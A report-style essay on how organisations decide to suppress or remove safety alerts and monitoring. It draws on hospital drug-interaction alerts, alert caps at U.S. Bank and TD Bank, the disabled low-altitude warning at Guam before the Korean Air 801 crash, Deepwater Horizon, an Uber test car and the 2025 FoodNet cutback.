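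Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, studied 1,144 patients on opioids in five Australian hospitals, some of which introduced alerts. The alerts were associated with 45% lower odds of a potential interaction, but with no significant change in the interactions that pharmacists considered clinically relevant. An evaluation of interactions of all kinds, apparently in the same hospitals, found that only 200 of 37,229 potential interactions had harmed a patient. Baysari, Li and colleagues conclude from this, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, that hospitals should use a narrow range of well-designed alerts aimed at preventing harm.

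These results justify removing many alerts, but they do not show which ones. They are averages over whole alert systems, so an alert that prevents one death in several years would hardly affect them. Harm was also too rare to estimate precisely. Only 11 of the 1,144 patients on opioids were harmed by a drug interaction, and a study with so few cases could easily miss a halving of the risk.

Mistaken overrides also have causes other than fatigue. The Harvard-affiliated practices had already removed many needless alerts. Their 1,718 prescribers received 24,849 interaction alerts in three years, or about five each per year, and overrode 60% of them. Slight and colleagues concluded that prescribers still override important alerts even when they see relatively few false ones.

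### Patients after the alerts are gone

Few hospitals that remove alerts measure what happens to patients afterwards. The Japanese hospital is a partial exception. Takizawa and colleagues report that after the survey it dropped the two types of alert it considered least important for safety. One appeared when a doctor prescribed a "powerful drug". The other appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, which reduces the hospital's payment under a government policy against excessive prescribing. Together they had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month.

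The researchers observed no harm to patients from the change, but they do not describe a systematic search for harm. They analysed prescriptions month by month for a year before and a year after. When the alert disappeared, the share with seven or more drugs jumped by about half a percentage point, which was statistically significant. There was no comparison hospital, so something else may have caused the increase. But the alert may have been restraining doctors' prescribing, even though they had ranked it the second most annoying of all. Prescriptions of powerful drugs did not jump, and their share then began to decline.

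The best evidence that fewer alerts can be safer comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The researchers, including Tinka Bakker, showed doctors alerts only for drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. As a result, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that staff also monitored such combinations better and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

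Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may have come from adding good alerts rather than removing bad ones. The team sorted alerts by the danger to intensive care patients, not by how often staff overrode them. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the team has published lists of which drug combinations need an alert in intensive care and which do not, so other units need not repeat the work.

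### Severity tiers, quieter displays and repairs

A hospital can reduce interruptions without giving up the underlying checks. The Harvard-affiliated practices sorted interaction alerts into three tiers:

1. For a life-threatening interaction, the prescriber must stop one of the drugs before continuing.
2. For an interaction likely to cause serious injury, the prescriber must cancel the order or give a reason for overriding the alert.
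3. For a less serious interaction, the warning appears on the screen without interrupting.

Experts can assign a tier from what they know about the drugs, before anyone has been injured, so they can put a rare but deadly interaction in the top tier from the start. Staff cannot override alerts in that tier, so the override rate can't be used to judge them. Poly and colleagues note that such "hard stops" may reduce mistaken overrides but need care. A wrong one could keep a patient from getting a drug they need.

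Assigning alerts to tiers by drug alone ignores differences between patients and wards, and those differences caused much of the disagreement in the Dutch hospital. Van der Sijs and colleagues therefore suggest studying alerts that depend on the doctor's specialty, and warnings that appear only when nobody is measuring the patient's drug levels or the results are outside limits.

Staff sometimes override an alert because it is faulty. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. They examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff, excluding those for drug interactions and drug allergies. Eleven of the alerts they examined accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

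One of the eleven alerts was meant to help nurses find patients with suicidal thoughts and arrange an assessment. It fired 141,431 times in six months, and nurses dismissed it 98% of the time. A panel of experts traced the problem to the alert's design. It reacted to diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission, and it gave nurses no way to act on it directly. Judged by its override rate, it was one of the least useful alerts in the hospital. But the override rate reflected a badly chosen trigger. The danger of suicide remained, and deleting the alert would have removed a check for it.

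Another alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, although the technical team found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Around that time, the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. A change in hospital policy can thus make an alert look worse.

Overrides are a useful guide to repairing alerts. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that many of the reasons staff can choose describe the alert as inaccurate, which suggests that hospitals could make the alerts more specific.

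At the Birmingham hospital, only 9.7% of the allergy alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts because the patient had received the drug before. The upper figure is risky because it includes doses given before the allergy was recorded, and one of those may have caused the reaction. The lower figure includes only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. Even then, a recorded dose does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug, particularly in a hospital where doctors override nearly every warning.

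### Models that predict overrides

Some researchers train models to predict which alerts staff would dismiss, so that hospitals can hide them. Graafsma and colleagues reviewed ten studies that used artificial intelligence to improve drug alerts. One, by Liu and colleagues, used nearly 3.5 million alerts to predict users' responses.

A model trained to predict overrides learns from data that give the same label to correct overrides, mistaken ones and those followed by closer monitoring, so a more accurate model reproduces more of the mistakes. In Nanji's study, a model that predicted overrides perfectly would hide 78 of every 100 kidney alerts, including 69 that the experts thought staff should have heeded. At the Birmingham hospital, a model that always predicted an override would be correct for 98.9% of all allergy alerts and 98.5% of those with a potentially life-threatening reaction, but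 acting on its predictions would remove every allergy alert.

Hiding an alert also removes the data that could show the model was wrong to hide it, because staff cannot accept an alert they never see. To keep collecting that data, the hospital has to continue showing a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise hide. Software that filters bedside monitor alarms has the same problem. One competition for such software in intensive care penalised silencing a real alarm more heavily than letting a false one through.

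MedAware, a commercial system, avoids the flawed label by predicting prescription errors rather than staff reactions. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel it produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based system, and more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions. If the second figure is a rate per alert, as seems likely, a hospital that relied on MedAware alone would make roughly 90% fewer changes in total. Some of the lost changes would have been needless, but others might have prevented harm.

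MedAware may be more useful as an addition to fixed rules than as a replacement. In a study at two medical centres in Boston, 68.2% of its alerts concerned possible errors that the existing system would not have flagged, and reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of its alerts clinically valid. Hospitals have little experience with any of these models. Of the ten studies that Graafsma and colleagues reviewed, only two put the alerts into practice, and none tested its model on data from outside the original setting.

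## Alert caps and thresholds in bank transaction monitoring

Doctors at least see the drug alerts they dismiss, but a bank can set its monitoring software so that an alert never appears. At least two of the largest banks in the United States did this to hold down the cost of investigating alerts.

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to look for signs of terrorist financing and money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime). If suspicious transactions add up to $5,000 or more, the bank must report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Police and prosecutors use the reports to open investigations and find accomplices.

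### From transaction to report

*United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the Justice Department's criminal charges in one of the two cases, outlines how monitoring works. Software checks transactions against a set of scenarios, or rules, each written for one suspicious pattern. Each scenario has thresholds, often an amount of money and a time period. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a TD Bank rule that flagged personal accounts receiving at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. When an account meets a scenario's conditions, the software raises an alert. An analyst then examines the activity and closes the alert, refers it for fuller investigation or files a report.

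A bank can set a cap instead of a threshold, so that the software raises alerts only on, say, the 500 accounts with the highest risk scores each month. Whether an account is reviewed then depends on how suspicious the other accounts are. If crime at the bank doubles, the cap stays the same, so some accounts that would have triggered an alert the month before no longer do.

### Tuning rules by yield

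Compliance staff adjust thresholds from time to time, a process they call tuning. They are often guided by a rule's yield, the share of its alerts that lead to a report. Yield is close to precision, but an alert counts as productive if the investigator found the activity suspicious enough to report, even if nobody confirms a crime.

Yield, like precision, falls with the base rate. Suppose a bank with a million customers runs two rules, each aimed at a different scheme. Each rule catches 80% of the customers who use its scheme and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. If 1,000 customers use the first scheme, its rule raises about 800 productive alerts and 5,000 unproductive ones, a yield of 14%. If ten customers use the second scheme, its rule raises eight productive alerts and about 5,000 unproductive ones, a yield of 0.16%. If the bank dropped every rule with a yield below 1%, it would lose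 the second rule, regardless of how much harm the ten customers' payments could cause.

A rule's overall yield is also a poor guide to where its threshold should be, because that depends on the accounts near the threshold. A rule might have a yield of 50% overall but 2% among the alerts that only just qualify. Raising its threshold slightly would then save a lot of work and lose few reports.

### Removing a rule removes the evidence

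An investigator's decision is often the bank's only record of whether a transaction was suspicious. Statisticians call such a record a label, and a transaction that raises no alert normally never gets one. If the bank has no other source of information,

reports filed = real cases × sensitivity × share of alerts reviewed

Suppose ten customers are using a scheme and a rule catches 80% of them. The bank files eight reports if it reviews every alert, about four if it reviews a random half, and none if it switches the rule off. Reports would also stop if all ten customers had closed their accounts, so a manager may take the lack of reports as proof that switching off the rule was right.

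A model trained on the bank's past reports has the same gap. If its developers treat every unreviewed transaction as innocent, the model learns to classify the scheme as harmless because nobody was looking for it when the data was collected.

Missed fraud is easier to discover than missed money laundering, because the victim usually complains. The payments firm would hear about an $8 million attack whether or not Rule B was running. A money launderer has no reason to complain, so the bank may hear of the scheme only from the police. One network that laundered money through TD Bank posed as a wholesale jewellery business. According to the Justice Department, the bank filed no suspicious activity report on it until law enforcement got in touch in April 2022. By then the accounts had been open for over 13 months, and nearly $120 million had passed through them.

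### How U.S. Bank matched its alerts to its staff

In 2004, U.S. Bank, the fifth largest in the country, began using a monitoring program called SearchSpace. One part of it, Security Blanket, scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer. The other part consisted of 22 rules, which the bank called Queries.

On the vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts. The bank cut this number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although it was growing, according to a statement of facts that its parent company later accepted as part of a settlement with the Justice Department. Managers usually justified the cuts by pointing out that the Queries were more likely to detect suspicious activity.

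A Query finds only the pattern it was written to find, whereas a score for unusual behaviour can in principle pick up a scheme that nobody has thought of. The argument was reasonable judged by yield, but the bank was cutting back the part of its system best suited to finding new schemes.

It also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts. For several rules on wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 these rules flagged more than 57,000 customers, some of whom may have been counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. The bank reviewed every alert from the remaining Queries, which seldom produced any. Because the caps applied to busy rules rather than rare ones, the case is better evidence about missing labels than about any bias against rarity.

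The bank capped alerts mainly because it was short of staff. In 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets and 32 people investigating possible money laundering. An internal document from as early as 2005 acknowledged that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk.

From at least 2007 the bank measured what its thresholds missed by running below-threshold tests, in which investigators examined a sample of cases that had just failed to qualify for an alert. In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 such cases had led to a report (36%, though the memo gives 26%). In the year to November 2011, the rate averaged between 30% and 80% for the four Queries tested. The people who set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators for the extra alerts.

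In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests altogether because it had too few investigators. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), might ask to read them. The minutes instead gave the reason that most of these customers would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. The argument also didn't account for the delay before those reviews.

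A new officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the Security Blanket cap. In February 2013, staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. A bank can therefore use fixed thresholds and still set them to meet a quota.

### Counting the missed reports

In 2015 the OCC required the bank to review some of its old transactions. That review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, according to the Justice Department's *The United States Department of the Treasury vs. U.S. Bank National Association* (2018). The review covered only certain periods, mostly of six months each, so it did not count everything the bank had missed since 2009.

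| Source of the late reports | Reports | Value of transactions | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers | 136 | over $120 million | about $880,000 |
| Caps on alerts and narrow Queries | 987 | over $220 million | about $220,000 |
| Western Union transfers at its branches | 431 | over $12 million | about $28,000 |
| All late reports | 2,121 | $719 million | about $340,000 |

The first three rows leave 567 reports unexplained. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) attributes more than that, 1,528 reports worth over $318 million, to suppressed alerts, so the damage done by the caps alone is uncertain. On average, the Western Union transfers were three times as important as the high-risk customers by number of reports, but a tenth as important by value. Weighting by value can understate the importance of payments for terrorism or human trafficking, because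 these can be small.

U.S. Bank's parent company agreed to a penalty of $528 million, and the bank paid another $70 million to FinCEN, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. Reviewing all 24,179 extra alerts would have cost about $12 million, even at $500 each, ten times what the invented payments firm spends per alert.

FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. Two subordinates had told him that the capped system was inadequate, and staff had warned in memos that the team was "stretched dangerously thin". Penalties on individuals matter here because the person who saves money by cutting alerts rarely bears the loss from what the bank then misses.

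### The limits of below-threshold testing

Below-threshold testing partly solves the problem of missing labels by labeling cases that the bank would otherwise ignore. It also takes little work, since the 47 cases in the 2009 memo were enough to show that something was wrong.

The results apply only to the cases sampled, which lie close to the threshold. In 2014 a consultant examined 68 accounts that had fallen below the Query limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. For Security Blanket the figure was 21 out of 97, or 22%. Yet the later review, which also covered other gaps in the monitoring, led to only one report for every 11 extra alerts. Suspicious activity probably becomes less common further below the threshold, so a bank would have expected far too many reports if it had applied the 30% to 80% rate from the earlier tests to all its suppressed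 alerts.

Small samples also favour common schemes. Suppose the rare rule from the earlier example has the same 0.16% yield just below its threshold as above it. A sample of 47 cases then has only about a 7% chance of containing one that deserves a report. A bank that lowers a threshold only when the test finds a high share of reportable cases will almost never lower this one, even if each missed case is a disaster.

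The method mainly misses schemes for which no rule exists, because there is no threshold to sample beneath. In May 2021 an analyst at TD Bank looked into possible human trafficking after a colleague noticed odd transactions and filled in a referral form. According to FinCEN, many of the accounts used payment apps, including Zelle. No automated alert had flagged the activity, and testing below the thresholds of unrelated rules might never have found it.

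Banks therefore need evidence that does not depend on their rules, such as staff referrals and requests from police and courts. U.S. Bank and TD Bank neglected such evidence. In 2010, employees at U.S. Bank proposed a system that would have raised 340 alerts a month from subpoenas and other legal demands, but their superior said this was impractical until the bank had staff to handle the alerts. The bank also left referrals about Western Union transfers uninvestigated until June 2013. The consultant estimated that, as a result, it failed to file about 77 reports from mid-2009 to the end of 2011 alone. TD Bank told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

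### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth largest in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024. It admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings. Its executives had followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from year to year. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

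The biggest effect was on coverage. The bank ran no automated monitoring of domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques, or several other kinds of transaction. According to the Justice Department, this left out 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Many of these transactions carried little risk. But in 2012 the bank had raised its risk rating for domestic electronic transfers to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them, and an executive still rejected a proposal for new rules.

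The bank removed at least nine scenarios between 2014 and 2023, and prosecutors found that it added none from at least 2014 to late 2022. FinCEN, however, counts a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015. Almost all of the few changes the bank made were meant to reduce the number of alerts. For its rules on high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false alarms, so staff could take a country off the list but not add one, however the risks changed.

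Around 2011 the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to test them, adjust their thresholds and switch them on again. They stayed off until late 2022, and as a result two laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars through the bank in transactions that raised no alerts. The larger network was run by Da Ying Sze, who sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day and bribed employees with gift cards. This is the clearest example in either case of a scenario whose removal mattered. But FinCEN also found that an analyst had singled out one of Sze's supposed clothing companies in a regular report on the biggest users of cash, and that the senior officer who received the report asked only for it to come out less often. Switching the scenarios back on would have helped only if somebody had acted on the alerts.

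Some of the remaining rules, like the disabled switch at Buncefield, failed to trigger because they did not work. When the bank added Zelle to its monitoring in 2020, it used two rules designed for wire transfers, including the one for transfers of $10,000 within five business days. But Zelle payments were limited to $10,000 in any 30 days, and prosecutors concluded that the rules targeted activity that effectively could not occur through Zelle. The bank nevertheless cited them to a regulator as evidence that it monitored the service.

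The bank also dropped a plan to add Zelle to certain terrorist-financing scenarios, because an analysis showed that doing so would raise too many alerts. It decided to write a separate scenario instead, but managers later said they would add new scenarios only for an "exposed risk or regulatory need" and that any others were "regrettable spend". A risk that no rule monitors is unlikely to be exposed until the police find it. The separate Zelle scenario started in February 2023, almost six years after customers got access to Zelle.

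TD Bank's managers knew about the U.S. Bank settlement. In 2018 a senior executive assured an oversight committee that TD Bank did "a lot of analysis and work below each threshold". By then the bank had in effect stopped this work, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

The bank and its parent agreed to pay over $1.8 billion to settle the Justice Department's case. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty and said the bank had wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

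### The case for fewer alerts

Most alerts probably waste investigators' time. Even in U.S. Bank's review of transactions it had wrongly ignored, about 91% of the new alerts led to no report. The bank's staff also couldn't have worked through every alert, because 57,000 customers flagged in a month by the wire rules alone would have meant about 1,900 for each of its roughly 30 investigators.

An alert cannot help catch a crime until someone reviews it, and a backlog delays the review of later alerts. TD Bank had over 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018. In 2019, a consultant told the bank that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not concentrate on high-risk customers. Large numbers of alerts can also make it harder for staff to recognise a crime. The bank had raised numerous alerts about an earlier fraud by a Florida lawyer but still failed to report some $900 million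 in suspicious activity on time, partly because its staff had too little training to recognise it.

These facts support improving the rules more than reducing their number. TD Bank applied the same dollar thresholds to a sole trader as to one of the country's largest companies, although a normal day's business for the company would be extraordinary for the trader. Setting separate thresholds for different kinds of customer could have cut false alarms without letting more schemes go undetected. When a review found that adding every high-risk country to the rules on cash machines would raise alerts by more than 250%, staff suggested updating the list and tightening another setting at the same time.

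American regulators are moving towards the critics' position. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks shift resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas and away from what it called a "check-the-box" exercise. Once a bank had properly established a programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the programme ran. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, which would aim enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones.

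The proposals would probably not have excused U.S. Bank or TD Bank, whose failures were systemic. But they could make it easier to drop a single rule for a rare scheme, since the omission may look isolated until the scheme succeeds. FinCEN's proposal keeps independent testing, which would have to focus on whether a programme is effective. However, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, auditors should not substitute their own judgement for a bank's risk-based decisions about the programme's design.

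Much would then depend on how a bank decides that an area is low-risk. When a regulator asked TD Bank why it did not monitor domestic electronic transfers, the bank replied that it had always rated them low-risk. It later looked for the analysis behind that rating and could not find any.

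## Warnings and monitoring programmes switched off as a nuisance or a cost

TD Bank meant to switch off its cash scenarios only long enough to test them, but they stayed off for about eleven years. Temporary switch-offs can last this long because nothing prompts anyone to end them. A noisy warning gives the people who hear it a reason to complain every day, while nobody records the accidents it prevents. Once the warning is off, the complaints stop, and somebody has to remember to switch it back on, knowing that the noise will return. Similarly, managers see the expense of a monitoring programme in every budget, as U.S. Bank's did when it set its caps by staffing.

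The longer a check stays switched off, the greater the risk. If the payments firm switched off Rule B, the chance of a large attack while it was off would be about 4% over one month and about 71% over 30 months.

### The low-altitude warning at Guam

Air traffic controllers on Guam, a US island territory in the Pacific, worked for 30 months with their minimum safe altitude warning almost entirely off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, introduced the warning in 1977, after an airliner crashed near Miami. The software compares an aircraft's altitude with a safe minimum for its location. If the aircraft is too low or soon will be, the software alerts the controller, who can warn the pilots.

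Guam's system dated from 1990 and covered the area within 55 nautical miles (102 km) of the radar. To stop numerous nuisance alerts, the FAA suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles. The system could then give alerts only in a ring one nautical mile wide, which was less than 4% of the original area and far from the airport's final approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the history of this change.

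| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1993 | Staff at Guam prepare the new settings |
| January 1994 | The FAA's technical centre delivers the modified software |
| February 1995 | The change takes effect |
| July 1995 | An FAA evaluation of the facility notes that the warning is off |
| April 1996 | New software comes into use with the same settings |
| April 1997 | A second evaluation does not mention the warning |
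| 6 August 1997 | Korean Air flight 801 crashes |
| 23 August 1997 | The FAA restores the warning |

According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at Guam, the regional office and the technical centre reportedly agreed to use the settings only until they found a better solution. No document records this agreement. When investigators asked, the FAA could not give specific reasons for the change.

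The evaluators noticed the switch-off in July 1995, but the FAA had no established policy on how the warning should operate, so they listed the problem as "informational", a category that required no follow-up. They also wrote that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots about it, but investigators never found one. The new software in 1996 then kept the exception as if it were a normal setting.

The FAA had already learned that switching off part of this warning could be dangerous. In 1989 an airliner approaching Kansas City hit power cables in an area where the FAA had suppressed alerts to reduce false alarms. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and the FAA added guidance to its rules. The NTSB closed the matter as satisfactorily resolved in January 1994, the month the technical centre delivered the Guam software.

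The FAA had one more chance to catch the problem shortly before the crash. On 18 July 1997, it briefed its staff on Guam on how to respond to low-altitude alerts, as part of a national programme. The main system could produce these alerts for almost none of their airspace.

An expiry date on the exception might have broken this pattern. If the software had restored the warning after, say, 90 days unless somebody renewed the exception, the nuisance alerts would have come back and staff would have had to decide whether to switch them off again. They could still have renewed the exception every time, but they would have had to record a reason and a name.

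### The 64 seconds before the crash

Flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, hit a hill about three miles from the runway at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) gives crew error as the probable cause. The captain did not brief or fly the approach properly, and the first officer and flight engineer did not monitor him effectively. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures. The FAA's suppression of the warning and poor management of the system also contributed to the accident.

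Investigators and FAA staff ran a simulation with the original settings. The warning would have sounded at the approach control centre about 64 seconds before the crash, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The centre had already handed the flight to the airport tower, so the approach controller would have had to call the tower controller, who would have had to call the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough for both calls and for the crew to climb away.

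It was enough time, but people would still have had to use it. When the alert was due, the approach controller was on the phone to another centre, and the call lasted another eight seconds or so. He was still responsible for monitoring the flight but was not doing so. A second radar system with a simpler version of the warning did produce an alert about six seconds before the crash, and it stayed on the screen for at least 23 seconds afterwards, but he did not notice it. However, that alert was only visual, and the suppressed one would also have made a sound.

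The crew had their own warnings. The FAA's *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468* describes how the ground proximity system warned that the plane was descending too fast and the first officer replied that the rate was fine. He proposed abandoning the landing about seven seconds before impact. A call from the tower nearly a minute earlier would have given the crew far more time to react, though they might not have heeded it.

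### Restoring the warning and checking the rest

The FAA restored the warning at Guam 17 days after the crash by adjusting its settings. Controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have heard roughly 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash. If flight 801 was the only aircraft in real danger in that time, the warning's precision would have been about 0.006%, some 40 times lower than Rule B's, and a ranking by precision would have put it among the first checks to remove.

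But 18 alarms a day can also wear down attention. In October 1996 a light aircraft crashed in Maryland, killing three people, after setting off four low-altitude alerts at the radar centre handling it. None of the controllers the NTSB interviewed remembered any of the alerts. An investigator later found that the room's only speaker for them was covered with heavy paper, apparently held on with masking tape. Staff may silence a noisy warning themselves if managers leave it on without improving it.

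After the Guam crash, the FAA introduced or carried out several checks:

- It tested and recertified the warning at all 193 sites that had it. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar.
- It told managers to report all problem areas, and helped two sites that had many false alarms to reduce them.
- It flew test aircraft at 23 sites. At Florence, South Carolina, this revealed another area without alerts, which the FAA had not known about.
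- It made a test flight and a ground certification compulsory before any new radar comes into service, with periodic repeats.
- It added the warning to its routine evaluations of air traffic facilities.
- It began to set up central oversight of the warning software and of changes to it.

A survey of ten sites also found that most controllers knew little about how the warning worked. Three facilities had entered the wrong kind of altitude, and at two of them this put the warning hundreds of feet too low.

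Checking the equipment was still not enough to show that an alarm reached the right person. In September 1999 an FAA representative told the NTSB that the tower at Guam was receiving audible alerts. Two weeks later, an official of the company that ran the tower said the tower was not receiving them. The equipment was in place, but the alarm sounded only if approach control transferred the aircraft's data to the tower, which it never did. The FAA fixed this in October 1999, more than two years after the crash. A test flight with someone listening in the tower would have exposed the fault.

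Sometimes a warning produces so many false alarms that switching it off for a while is reasonable. The FAA took the warning at Aspen, in the mountains of Colorado, out of service for this reason, and said it had notified pilots.

### An oil rig and a test car

A bypass had lasted even longer on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. The crew had bypassed a system meant to cut off electrical power if the ventilation's safety features failed, since flammable gas might then reach a spark. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) records that somebody had told the chief electrician that the bypass was already five years old and that "the entire fleet" operated the same way.

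The rig's chief electronics technician also said that the crew routinely "inhibited" certain gas detectors so that false alarms would not wake people. The detectors still reported gas to a control panel but did not sound an alarm. *Critical Alarms*, a commentary on the shipping website gCaptain, disputes that inhibiting the detectors disabled the alarms. In its account, an inhibited alarm still sounded for the crew on watch, and only the automatic responses were off.

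Alarms did reach the bridge that night, but nobody there sounded the general alarm or shut down the engines. The crew had no training or procedures on when to shut them down, and leaving such decisions to people is safe only if they know what to do. Shutting down the engines at once might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. A siren in the sleeping quarters might not have saved any of the 11 who died, because witnesses last saw them in or near the drilling area.

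Uber's engineers designed the automated driving system in its test cars to hold back hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over. In March 2018, one of these cars, a Volvo, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

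The delay probably made little difference in this crash. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had also ruled out hard braking that would only make a collision less severe.

The loss of Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking probably mattered more. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give priority to one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when a British research centre staged the crash with a dummy, the car also either avoided the dummy or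 slowed down significantly.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the operators in each car from two to one, after a new tablet made it easier to take notes on the system's behaviour. A second operator might have objected to the first using a phone. Supervisors could have discovered phone use from the in-car video of operators, but they rarely reviewed it.

Uber could not have learned from the crash record that it needed these protections. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and ten years of records for that stretch of road listed no injured pedestrians. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and kept Volvo's systems on. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that they would not interfere with Volvo's.

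### Switch-offs that nobody investigates

Investigators examined these switch-offs because people had died. They do not normally write a long report about a warning that somebody switched off without consequences, so accident reports cannot show how often switching off a warning leads to harm. If 100 airports switched off a warning for a year and one had a crash that the warning would have prevented, the rate of harm would be one in 100, but the only investigation would cover the airport with the crash.

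The inspections after the Guam crash uncovered some of the missing cases. A test flight, not a crash, exposed the gap at Florence. But two or three such sites do not give a rate either. Estimating one would require recording every switch-off from the day it began, how long it lasted and how many aircraft flew through the area, then comparing accidents there with accidents at sites where the warning stayed on.

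Accident reports also leave out cases where a warning worked. If a controller hears an alert and tells a pilot to climb, the flight lands safely and usually nobody investigates. The reports therefore omit both removals that did no harm and alarms that helped, and it is hard to say which omission distorts the picture more.

The simulation for flight 801 avoids part of this problem because it estimates what the warning would have done in one particular accident. It supports the claim that the switch-off mattered in that crash, but the manager of another airport cannot use it to estimate how likely a crash is if the warning there is switched off for a month.

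### The 2025 cut to food-poisoning surveillance

One way to avoid choosing cases by their outcome is to examine a removal before its outcome is known. FoodNet is a network through which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), two other federal agencies and ten state health departments track infections from food. It covers about 16% of the US population. Its staff regularly contact more than 700 laboratories and audit them to make sure they report every case.

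Until 1 July 2025, the participating states had to report infections with eight kinds of microbe. The CDC's *About FoodNet* confirms that since then they have had to report only *Salmonella* and STEC, a group of dangerous *E. coli* strains. Reporting is optional for the other six, including *Listeria* and *Campylobacter*. The CDC says that other systems now monitor these infections and that the change lets staff concentrate on core activities. CIDRAP News' *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program* reports that NBC News obtained CDC talking points suggesting that reduced federal funding was the reason.

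The government also made reporting optional for *Campylobacter*, which makes about 1.5 million Americans ill each year, so it did not drop only the rarest infections. But *Listeria* fits the pattern of a rare and severe failure. It is the country's third leading cause of death from food poisoning. About one in 16,000 cases of food poisoning in the United States is fatal, whereas a *Listeria* outbreak from deli meat in 2024 made at least 61 people ill and may have killed ten of them. The true gap is smaller, because the 61 were known cases and mild ones often go undiagnosed.

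The CDC has a reasonable defence. *Listeria* has its own surveillance programme, and the national system for notifiable diseases also covers it. A separate laboratory network detects outbreaks, which FoodNet was never designed to do, and the CDC has not changed that network. Minnesota still requires reports on all eight microbes and Maryland plans to keep tracking them, though officials in Colorado said they might have to cut back.

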